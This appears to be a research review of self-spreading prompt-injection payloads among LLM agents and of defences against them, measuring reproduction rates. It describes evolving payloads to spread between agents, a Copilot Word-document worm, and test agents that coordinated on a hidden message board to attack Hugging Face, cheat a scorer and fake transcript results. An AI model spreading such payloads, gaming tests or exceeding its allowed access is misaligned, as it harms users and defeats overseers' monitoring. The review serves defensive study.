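The more safeguards operators have switched on, the more an undefended test overstates present risk. *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran its assistants in OpenClaw, which by default doesn't check what an assistant saves to memory and lets it contact any public website. Operators who keep those defaults have the same gaps. The strictest written security rules that *AgentWorm* tested appeared in fewer than 2% of the configuration templates it examined.

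Human review is the larger omission. The simulated users follow a fixed schedule of requests, so none of them notices strange text in a report, asks a colleague about it or deletes it. The infection rates therefore apply to workplaces where people pass documents on without reading them closely.

### A coding team and a chain of brief meetings

Papadopoulos and colleagues, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic, tested payloads in two settings. In the first, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The seed agent had the payload in its system prompt and could only send messages. The other five could also run commands, edit files and take tasks from a queue. Two of the ideologies they tested were mostly benign (whale welfare and AI welfare) and two were harmful (AI supremacy and the supremacy of one country).

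A language model repeatedly revised each payload, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best, typically over nine generations. They tuned the benign payloads on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the harmful ones only on Gemini, because every attempt on Haiku had failed.

Benign payloads spread on both models, while harmful ones generally spread only on Gemini. The AI-supremacy payload also spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents often altered files to make this payload persist, but they sent a network command in only 1 of 20 trials.

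The second setting is a chain that tests onward spread. Two agents exchange messages for ten turns each and then lose their context, so the payload can survive only in files. Each newly infected agent then meets uninfected ones. The researchers run a fixed number of these meetings at each hop, and the adoption rate is the share that end in infection.

Payloads tuned on the team did badly in the chain. Of six, two infected no other agents and one lasted only a few hops. The other three lasted ten hops, but the agents carrying them showed little of the original ideology. After the researchers tuned new payloads on the chain, some kept spreading for ten hops with their message intact. A payload's success therefore depends on the setting it was tuned for as well as the model.

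The researchers also tuned four payloads containing a request for an action, ranging from creating a text file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini. Most infected agents (88%) stored the payload in an editable file that the harness inserts into the system prompt, and they infected the other agent in 55% of their meetings. The remaining 12% stored it in other files and infected the other agent in only 17% of their meetings.

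The weighted average is about 50%, so an infected agent would have to meet more than two others to sustain an outbreak. If an operator made the system-prompt file read-only, and every infected agent then behaved like the 12% that chose another file, each would have to meet about six others. This is a rough estimate, since agents that chose another file may differ from agents that had no choice.

The evidence of immunity is stronger for Sonnet 4.6 than for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when the researchers tried to tune payloads against it, including harmless ones. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI-supremacy payload, but this is weak evidence of immunity because the researchers had tuned that payload on Gemini. In the chain, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action payloads as Haiku.

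### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a short paragraph to the standing instructions of the agents that met the seed, warning them about self-spreading ideas and telling them to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. The warning stopped the action payloads from spreading, even though the researchers had not optimised its wording. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the payload, so the warning probably raised the recovery rate as well as lowering the adoption rate.

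The original payloads had been tuned without the warning, so the researchers re-tuned all four against Haiku agents that had received it. They tested more than 150 payloads over 15 generations, and none spread beyond the first hop. The first agent usually refused, though one version of the advertising payload infected it about 5% of the time.

This is a better test than many defences get, but weaker evidence than 150 independent failures, because many of the payloads were revisions of one another and the search normally tested each candidate in only three short chains. A search that almost never succeeds also produces little information to guide later attempts. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injected instructions, had this problem with an attack that adapts to the defence. The attack never received a useful signal, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

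The main search in *Mind Viruses* never found a file-deleting payload that spread on Haiku, but a different search method, run by a more capable model, did find one, so the first failure was misleading. The researchers report testing the warning only with their evolutionary search, and only on Haiku, the more resistant of their two main models. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated payload might get past the warning.

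Written rules worked less well in *AgentWorm*, which tested increasingly detailed security instructions on four other models, with 180 trials at each level. Even the most detailed rules were unreliable on their own. The difference may be due to the models or to how the payloads arrived, since some *AgentWorm* payloads came in software packages that the agent already trusted. The warning in the chain may also have worked better because it specifically described self-spreading requests, which every successful payload in the chain depended on.

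The warning may also make agents refuse harmless requests to do something and tell others, an effect the experiment did not measure. People in a team often make such requests, for example when they switch to a new file format.

### Search effort behind each payload

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports how much searching each payload took. One trial run tests one candidate payload in one development workflow. The cost covers calls to the target model but not to the AI agent that ran the search. The last two columns show how often trial runs reached hop 2 during the search and how often the final payload reached it in new workflows.

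| Base model | Trial runs | Cost | Trial runs reaching hop 2 | Final payload reaching hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $1.71 | 92% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33.18 | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89.44 | 40% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $198.58 | 13% | 57% |
| Grok 4.6 | 571 | $58.97 | 13% | – |

Tuning seems to have made little difference for GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2.6, since the average trial did as well as the final payload. For Luna, the final payload reached hop 2 more than four times as often as the average trial. The comparison is rough because the workflows differed, but it suggests that Luna's 57% mainly applies to an attacker willing to spend a long time searching for a payload, which would not take much money.

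The rule for ending a search also affected the results. The researchers continued until a payload reached hop 2 in more than half of runs, so every model in the main results had already met that threshold. They stopped the Grok 4.6 search at a success rate of about 20% because of its cost, and left Grok out of the main results. Luna's rate was about 10% at a similar point, then stayed near zero for roughly 1,500 more trial runs before rising. The researchers expect that Grok's rate would also have risen, but they did not check, so its result is not evidence that Grok is either immune or susceptible.

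Researchers introduce a separate error if they pick the best of many payloads and report the same scores they used to pick it. Suppose 40 payloads each have a true success rate of 30%, and a researcher tries each one ten times. There is about an 86% chance that the best one will succeed at least six times. *Share-Borne AI Virus* avoids this error by freezing each payload and testing it on new workflows and goals. However, testing on new workflows does not remove the advantage of having tuned the payload on the same model.

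*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a 69% adoption rate for Luna, but in OpenAI's own tests, indirect injections succeeded against Luna in 2.94% of attempts on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's figure is an average across several test environments, while the 69% is for a single payload selected after 4,002 trial runs. Neither figure measures how often a deployed agent would adopt the payloads it encounters.

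Rates measured with tuned payloads can also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses and fix them before wider release. A payload tuned on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next, although a new search might find one that works.

### Blocking the outside server and screening memory

The main payload in *Share-Borne AI Virus* depends on an outside server, so blocking outgoing connections should weaken it. A version that needs no server fully infected 21% of assistants from one seed document, compared with 32% to 73% in the main experiments. This gap does not measure the effect of a network block, because the researchers tested that version on a different model and searched much less for a better payload. Every revision they tried did worse than the starting payload, so they used the original and treat 21%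 as a lower bound.

The same study tested a classifier that screens memory writes by checking an assistant's list of memories for signs of injected instructions. It flagged all 104 infected lists from the main template and none of the 104 ordinary ones. But it also flagged all 24 lists that contained legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering.

The researchers then changed the question to ask whether any instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. False alarms fell to 4 of 24 benign lists, though with so few lists the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The screen still caught every infected list from the main template, and 11 of 12 written in other styles. It is poor at finding false beliefs that come without instructions. The original question caught one in five of these. The screen therefore protects against onward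 spread better than against goal infection.

An imperfect screen could still stop an outbreak. In the 30-assistant simulations, where early R was 1.66, stopping about 40% of new infections would have been enough. The screen would easily manage this if it worked as well on live assistants as on stored lists, but the researchers tested it only on stored lists and did not tune a payload against it.

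### Removing infected images before they spread

Ma and colleagues tested a defence in a population of agents that exchange images, as in *Agent Smith*. Before chatting, each agent simulates several conversations with itself while playing different characters. A clean agent should choose varied images and produce varied text. If both are unusually repetitive, the defence treats the agent as infected. If the agent's behaviour has just changed, the defence removes the newest image. Otherwise, it searches the agent's album for the infectious image by repeatedly halving the album.

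In runs with 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, the defence kept the cumulative infection ratio at or below 5.47% (7 agents, probably including the initial four), compared with 100% without a defence. In most settings the ratio was zero because the defence removed every harmful image before the first chat, so those runs provide little evidence about recovery during an outbreak. A better test of recovery started with up to 32 infected agents, and infections still returned to zero within two or three rounds.

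In a separate test, the defence removed 97.7% of harmful images but kept only 80.6% of harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of clean agents, so a clean agent that ran the check before each of 64 rounds would be flagged about four times. The simulated conversations doubled the running time. Ma and colleagues measured the variety of agents' conversations but not whether the agents could still complete a task.

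The evidence from other models is less reliable than it looks. The reported infection figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP without the defence are identical in every column, probably because somebody copied one set by mistake. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to adapt, because a payload needs repetitive behaviour to spread and the defence is designed to detect repetition. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it with an adaptive attack.

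### Fixed payloads make defences look better

In security research, a static attack is one chosen without reference to the defence, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks.

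*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences with low failure rates against static attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. But the static rate comes from 420 cases and the adaptive rate from 40 selected for being vulnerable, so the difference partly reflects the choice of cases.

A static test can also make a useless defence look effective. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear to block nearly everything. Similarly, if R for contagion is already 0.1 without a safeguard, a low R with the safeguard doesn't show whether the safeguard works.

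Some safeguards do withstand attackers that adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary software, which examined each reply before the user received it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The experiment tested for leaked secrets, though, and a known secret is probably easier to recognise than an idea that agents can reword.

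These results are about single agents. Spreading is harder than succeeding once, because the payload must get past the safeguard at every hop, often after an agent has reworded it. A defence that fails 50% of the time against one adaptive attack might still keep R below 1 if agents have few contacts.

### Reporting R with and without each safeguard

A fair experiment would measure R with no safeguard, with each safeguard alone and with all of them together, keeping the agents, contacts and seeds the same. It would test each condition with both the original payload and one re-tuned against that condition. The table shows invented results for a population in which R is 2 without safeguards.

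| Safeguard | R, original payload | R, re-tuned payload | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Warning | 0.1 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Memory screen | 0.2 | 1.4 | 89% |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.6 | 87% |

Either safeguard looks sufficient against the original payload, but the re-tuned payload could still cause an outbreak if the operator used only the memory screen. Researchers should measure the combined effect of the safeguards rather than calculate it from the separate results. If both safeguards stopped exactly the same payloads, adding the screen to the warning would leave R at 0.8.

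Researchers should give the search the same budget in every condition and report how R changes as the budget grows. They should show that the search can find a payload that spreads when there is no safeguard. Otherwise, a low R might only mean that the search was poor. Final measurements should use new tasks and a frozen payload, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

An experiment can also include human review as a condition. If reviewers read one in five handoffs and catch 80% of the infected ones they read, they stop 16% of transmissions, which would lower an R of 2 to about 1.7. Researchers should measure the catch rate with people doing their normal work, because reviewers who know they are looking for a payload will probably catch more.

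To measure how much the safeguards interfere with useful work, researchers should run the same ones with no payload present and record completed tasks, false alarms and running time. The tasks should include legitimate requests to save an instruction or pass one on, because a warning or memory screen is most likely to block these.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Peigné and colleagues that measured both safety and cooperation. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and the researchers gave each one an invented memory of refusing a malicious message and warning the others. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 90.0%. Agents accepted 87.6% of unusual but harmless requests, compared with 87.1% before. The safety figures would fit 30 runs per condition. If so, the improvement was only four runs and could easily be chance.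 Wu and colleagues, however, cite the same research as showing that defences which reduce spread can also impair collaboration.

Effective safeguards make R harder to measure, because they leave few infected agents to count. If infectiousness varied as much as in the 30-assistant simulations, distinguishing an R of 0.8 from one of 1.4 would take at least 60 infected agents in each condition. A single run with an effective safeguard may produce only a handful, so the researchers would need many separate runs.

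## Evidence from agents outside simulations

Apart from the Moltbook figures, whose formula can't return less than 1, every reproduction number so far comes from a population that researchers built. Agents elsewhere have left posts, documents and logs, but without the controls of an experiment these are easy to over-interpret. Field cases can establish four different things:

- **Attempted seeding:** somebody puts a payload where agents could read it.
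- **One-step adoption:** an agent takes up the payload from the seed.
- **Multi-hop spread:** an agent takes up the payload from another agent that had itself picked it up.
- **Lasting outbreak:** new infections continue after the original source has stopped.

None of the cases below clearly reaches the last of these, except among computer viruses.

### Attempted seeding on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people set up the agents and can tell them what to write. In January 2026, Riegler and Gautam of Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found hidden injected instructions in 506 posts, about 2.6% of those they sampled. Such posts could start the spread of unsafe behaviour, but the count doesn't show that any agent followed the instructions.

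Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for signs of spread in an archive of posts up to 18 March 2026. They first removed every post that mentioned a token at the centre of a spam campaign, which cut the archive from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. A keyword search for phrases such as requests to repost left about 35,000 candidates, and a language model classified about 2,000 of these as real attempts to spread something from agent to agent. The researchers then looked for copies of each attempt by searching for posts with the same links or unusual names, the same runs of ten words, or a similar meaning.

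One or a few agents had written most of the posts in each of the resulting clusters, although the clusters looked like outbreaks at first. The most prominent payload was an invitation with instructions for agents to post in a particular forum, save this rule in memory and add the full invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals, probably run by one person, wrote the great majority of the posts. Some other agents followed the instructions, so there was one-step adoption on a live platform, but their posts stopped soon after the seven accounts stopped posting.

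A mock religion called Crustafarianism is a partial exception. Other agents kept posting about it for a short time after its main promoter slowed down. Its invitation included an installation command that overwrote an agent's standing instructions and memory, so an agent that ran it didn't need to be persuaded. But other agents wrote fewer than 10 posts containing the command. The religion was also popular with people, and some owners may have told their agents about it.

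The researchers' own attempts on a local copy of Moltbook suggest why spread was rare. Text payloads that worked in direct conversation failed there, partly because unrelated posts diluted them and partly because agents trusted the posts less.

### What no chains in 2,000 attempts can rule out

If the 2,000 posts were independent trials and none started a multi-hop chain, the formula for zero counts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate. But only about 400 authors wrote the posts, and if an author posts the same invitation ten times, the last nine failures add little information. Counting authors instead of posts raises the bound to 0.75%, which may still be too low because one person can run several accounts.

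The bound also assumes that the search would have found every chain. If the search would have found only half, the bound doubles. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens. Its last row is hypothetical and describes an archive in which the 2,000 posts came from only ten separate campaigns.

| Independent attempts | Search finds every chain | Search finds half | Search finds one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
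| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.75% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | No bound |

A search of archived public posts could miss a chain in several ways. An infected agent could pass the payload on by email, by private message or on another platform, as one Crustafarian post asked agents to do. It could reword the payload so heavily that the copy no longer resembled the original. The keyword search looked for explicit requests, so it would probably miss a payload that spread without one, such as a subliminal bias. Any chain among the 0.7 million posts that the researchers removed would also be missing.

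Human involvement causes the opposite error, overcounting, because when a person tells an agent to repost something, the repost looks like transmission between agents. Counting a single case, Crustafarianism, as a success among 400 authors raises the upper bound from 0.75% to about 1.2%.

The archive also records who posted but not who read, so the 0.75% is not an adoption rate. The explicit invitations people were posting on Moltbook in early 2026 probably rarely, if ever, spread by themselves. A payload tuned for the platform might spread more.

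### A worm in Word documents

Håkon Måløy, a security researcher, showed that a payload can copy itself through a commercial product. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that the payload is text in a Word document that people can't see but that Microsoft's Copilot assistant reads. If somebody uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the hidden instructions and copies them into the new file. Using that file as a template can trigger the attack again.

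Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published the findings after 144 days, with no fix in place, but withheld the text of the payload.

This is good evidence that the copying cycle works in software that people use at work. But it is only a demonstration, so it doesn't measure a success rate or show any infections among ordinary users. Estimating R would require knowing how many new documents people build from an infected one with Copilot, and what share of those receive a working copy. People could reuse a company template hundreds of times, but they probably never reuse most reports.

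The route resembles the one in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but the simulated assistants in that paper had to store the payload in memory and write it out during a later task. Copilot can copy the hidden text while it is writing the new document. Clearing its memory therefore would not stop the infection, and an operator would have to clean the documents instead.

Payloads can also arise without a human author. OpenAI's *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* (September 2026) describes self-copying payloads that arose during adversarial training, in which a model trains against attacks. They had no effect outside simulated tools, so they are not cases of spread in the field. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes another OpenAI report, in which models in training wrote injected instructions into the summaries that replace a context once it is full. This passes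 a payload to the same agent's later context, but not to a second agent.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the largest known case, no attacker wrote a payload. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Their assigned test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they could all install software through the same package store, Artifactory. Some of them found that they could leave messages there by creating folders with the messages as their names.

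The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Both organisations study risks from AI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking for a file, and other agents begin to find and write such notes |
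| 6 July | After an outage, OpenAI switches to a new copy of Artifactory, without the old messages |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests start two message boards, about five hours apart |
| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials on the main board |
| 11 July | An agent finds a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join the attack |
| 12 July | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at about 01:30 UTC |
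| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and disables the areas they used for messages |

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined it.

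That 90% depends on which agents are counted, so it isn't a general adoption rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. Most of the others may never have seen the board, so these lower percentages don't measure how well agents resisted the behaviour.

### Traces of transmission on the board

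Some of what the agents shared was too specific for many of them to have found independently. One agent discovered the credentials and posted them. Another reproduced the method for reading files on the servers and posted the result, after which participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. Hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have found the same unknown flaw within a few hours. The credentials and the method worked like the random markers that researchers plant in experiments.

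On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and the code to use it, which agents involved in the earlier incident had left in Artifactory. They used the key to regain administrator access. OpenAI reports this as a separate run, so material on a shared system could affect new agents on a different model days after most of the agents that left it there had stopped.

There is also evidence of spread over several hops, with one idea passing through at least three agents before reaching the one that carried it out. The first agent proposed leaving behind a script that would send the board information about the scoring process after the agent had finished its task. A second agent read early reports of these scripts and assigned other agents to continue the work. Those agents looked for volunteers, and one volunteer eventually sent back part of the command that started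 the scorer.

This agent-to-agent influence was fairly common. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random from their transcripts and found that 9 had received assignments that led back to the same coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. Some of the agents that received assignments may also not have carried them out.

### Why a shared board doesn't prove contagion

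Many of the agents had the same reason to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also had more time to explore and find the board. Both patterns would appear even if no agent had influenced another.

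The agents' training was another common cause. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. During that model's training, agents had sometimes exchanged information through improvised channels, and training had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI's new copy of Artifactory contained none of the old messages, yet agents started new boards within two days. Since the old messages can't explain the new boards, the cause was probably a habit the model had learned in training.

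The first two boards of 8 July also appear to have been independent discoveries, because the agent that started the main board didn't know about the earlier one. Wu and colleagues also raise the possibility that some agents learned about a channel from public information.

The personal mailboxes on the board show how easily a researcher could confuse invention with copying. An agent created the first one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, frustrated with the crowded main list, created another, apparently without knowing about the first. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at somebody else's mailbox and decided to use the same convention. A chart of mailboxes over time could make it look as if the practice spread from the first agent alone, although that agent may have influenced nobody.

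Wijk and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. But an agent's reasoning can be mistaken. The agent that started the main board believed that others had discovered messaging at the same time, when they were responding to its messages.

An agent can also have both reasons at once. One agent justified continuing the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The impossible task is a common cause and the peers' behaviour is social influence, and it isn't clear whether either would have been enough alone.

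### What spread, and how fast

The evidence is strongest for the spread of methods. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 seemed to want information about the scorer, while 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour and 21 wanted to help their peers. These categories overlap, and AI agents did the categorising with little human checking. Most of the agents therefore already had a motive to cheat and learned a new way to do so from the board.

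If the board had spread the motive to cheat, isolating the first few agents might have prevented most of the misconduct. If it mainly spread the method, isolated agents would still have tried to cheat, but with much less success. The incident fits the second explanation better, but it doesn't rule out that motives also spread to some extent. Agents sometimes gave up their own chance of passing the test because others asked them to, which a wish to pass doesn't easily explain.

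The number of participants can't be used to estimate R either, because it partly depended on OpenAI's schedule. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted, and after six hours 76 had. That is an average of one doubling every 31 minutes in the first three hours, but only about half a doubling in the next three. A logistic curve could fit this slowdown and give a plausible growth rate, but many more agents joined later because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and numbers fell on 12 July because runs ended.

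A shared board also makes it hard to tell which agent infected which, because when an agent takes up a behaviour after reading hundreds of messages, the behaviour has no single source. It would make more sense to treat the board as an infected document with many readers, and to measure how much each agent adds to it and how often reading it changes an agent's behaviour.

The most useful comparison would be with agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board. The transcripts leave these agents out, because Wijk and colleagues worked mainly with ones that mentioned the board's address. If agents without the board rarely attacked outside systems, the board would have contributed a lot to the attacks. If they often tried and failed, it would mostly have given agents the means to succeed.

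The agents weren't typical of deployed ones, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and it concerns how readily agents misbehave in the test, so it can't simply be applied to R. But it is a good reason not to assume that the 90% participation rate would apply to a commercial product.

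A second OpenAI incident provides weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the edit history of a public wiki, DSEWiki, that found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some agents exchanged answers or ways around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that agents had used a public wiki as a message board. However, the number of posts doesn't show how many agents changed their behaviour after reading one.

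### Which outbreaks anyone notices

Field data overrepresent large, conspicuous outbreaks. At OpenAI, an alert about network scanning on 27 June led staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. The next alarm followed an outage caused by the agents' heavy traffic. Unusual requests to internal systems triggered the alarm on 19 July. None of these alarms was designed to detect one agent copying another, so a less conspicuous case might have left no record.

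Suppose that 100 payloads reach real agents. Ninety stop at the first agent and ten spread widely. If operators notice 5% of the small cases and 80% of the large ones, they will record about 4.5 small cases and 8 large ones. Large outbreaks would make up 64% of recorded cases but only 10% of actual cases. The record would also omit most of the initial infections. Detection bias can therefore make a typical payload look more contagious than it is, and infection look rarer than it is.

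Infected agents may also alter the evidence. The agents on OpenAI's board developed ways to make a transcript show a false result for a command, and Wijk and colleagues found such results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different logs. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but acknowledge that they could have missed subtler false results.

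There was so much data that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Those agents made errors that took some time to catch, and they tended to accept the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. A count of "infections" made this way needs a human check on a random sample of transcripts, including some labelled clean.

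### Models of computer viruses against real outbreaks

Epidemic models have had a real test on computers before. In *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991), the IBM researchers Kephart and White modelled infection on a network of machines that share programs. They found that even an imperfect defence can prevent an epidemic if it keeps the infection rate below a threshold.

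*Measuring and Modeling Computer Virus Prevalence* (1993) compared epidemic models with records of virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had caused any incident. Those that did spread did so more slowly than exponentially, and surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses were infected. A model that assumed random mixing between machines would have predicted much faster growth for any virus above the epidemic threshold.

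Kephart and White explained the slow growth by assuming that people mostly exchange software with a few others, and the low prevalence by assuming that, once somebody finds an infected machine, people also check the machines around it. Both explanations are plausible, but they developed them after seeing the data. The measurements were more valuable for showing that the simpler model was wrong.

Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001, fitted a simple model much better. In *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver used the equation

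da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

where a is the share of vulnerable servers infected so far and K is the number of others that one infected server finds and infects per hour at the start. This is an SI model. They fitted it to hourly counts of the worm's connection attempts at a single organisation and estimated K at 1.8 per hour, which means that infections doubled about every 23 minutes early on.

The model fitted well because Code Red came unusually close to meeting its assumptions. Each infected server tried random internet addresses, so mixing was nearly uniform. Every copy ran the same code, and few owners cleaned their servers during the first hours. Researchers could also read the code to confirm how it chose its targets, instead of inferring this from the curve. The infection stopped spreading at the end of 19 July because of a date limit in the code, which a model fitted only to the rise in infections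 could not have predicted.

The worm's speed depended heavily on which servers its copies contacted. An earlier version exploited the same flaw, but a mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same sequence of addresses. New copies therefore mostly contacted servers that other copies had already tried, and that version spread slowly. The corrected version infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

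Measurement was easier in both studies than it is for agents. Kephart and White knew how many PCs were in their population, and antivirus software could recognise a virus by its exact code. Code Red chose addresses at random, so one organisation's logs were a fair sample of the worm's activity across the internet. On Moltbook, by contrast, nobody outside the company knows how many agents read a post, and an agent can reword a payload until no search finds it. Agents also choose what to open according to their tasks and contacts, so a decoy agent that waits for infected messages would sample only its own part of the network. Researchers would need decoys in many parts of the network, each with a known rate of reading, before they could infer much about the whole from the number of infections caught.

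## Applying a measured rate to a deployed system

The early R of 1.66 from *Share-Borne AI Virus* combines how the base models behaved with how many documents the simulated users shared, so an operator who runs 200 document-writing assistants can't apply it directly. The operator has to separate the two, keep whatever still applies and measure the rest again.

### Splitting R into three parts

For a payload that spreads through documents, R is roughly the product of three numbers:

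R = readers × carriage × adoption

"Readers" is the number of clean agents that read what an infected agent wrote. "Carriage" is the chance that the text they read contains the payload. "Adoption" is the chance that a clean agent takes up the payload after reading it.

The encounter rate from the simulations can't be used to estimate carriage. Carriage concerns only documents that infected agents write, whereas the encounter rate covers everything that clean agents read and so changes as an outbreak grows.

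The first number must be a count of agents rather than reads. Suppose carriage is 0.4, adoption is 0.7, and 4 agents each read 3 documents from the same infected author. Multiplying the 12 reads by 0.4 × 0.7 gives 3.4 infections, but this counts an agent more than once if more than one read would have infected it. If the reads are independent, each agent has a 63% chance of infection, so R is 4 × 0.63, or 2.5.

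The average also doesn't show how readers share documents. With 10 readers, R is 2.8 whether they all read the same document or each read a different one. But when they all read the same one, 60% of infected agents infect nobody because that document doesn't contain the payload, compared with only about 4% when each reads a different one. A single introduction is therefore much more likely to die out in a workplace where everyone reads the same document.

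*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses a finer split, into contact rate, active lifetime, delivery, success and persistence. This helps with planning controls, since resetting agents sooner shortens the active lifetime and filtering outgoing text lowers delivery. In the paper's example with two classes of agent, isolation and limits on persistence lower R0 from 1.09 to 0.38. The inputs are invented, so these values are not forecasts.

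### Which parts to measure again

| Part | Base model | Harness | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Little direct effect | How long files and memory keep the payload | Who opens whose documents, and how soon somebody cleans up |
| Carriage | How readily it repeats stored text | Which memory it loads, and any filter on outgoing text | What kinds of document users ask for |
| Adoption | How well it resists injected instructions | System prompt, permissions and memory screening | Which tasks bring agents into contact with the payload |

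The number of readers depends so heavily on the workplace that the operator always has to measure it there. Carriage and adoption are more likely to transfer, but neither depends on the model alone. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, overall adoption was 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.76 for Kimi-K2.6, but it fell to about 0.55 for both in the busiest workflows. Those workflows were also the largest and longest, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

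The model's name doesn't fully identify what the researchers tested. During their search for a payload, the same text had different effects on DeepSeek-V4-Pro depending on which company was serving the model. An operator who changes provider should therefore repeat the adoption test.

### Reweighting a laboratory result

Sometimes the operator can adjust a laboratory rate instead of measuring it again. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the New York effect is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's ages:

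P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means the researcher assigned the treatment.

For agents, x could be exposure to a payload, y adoption and z the type of task. Suppose the adoption rate in the laboratory is 0.8 when agents edit a document and 0.3 when they summarise one. If the laboratory used the two tasks equally often, its average adoption rate is 0.55. If 10% of tasks in the deployment are edits and the rest are summaries, the adjusted rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.35.

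This works only if agents doing the same task respond alike in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim show how it can fail when z is a proxy, such as language skill used in place of age. An operator who matches agents by job title could run into the same problem. If "support agents" could edit their own memory in the laboratory but can't in the deployment, matching by title would give the wrong rate.

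This reweighting also fails for anything that exposure changes. Whether an agent saves a payload to memory is a result of reading it, so "agents that save payloads" is not a group defined before exposure, as an age group is. The operator would have to find out how often deployed agents save such text after reading it.

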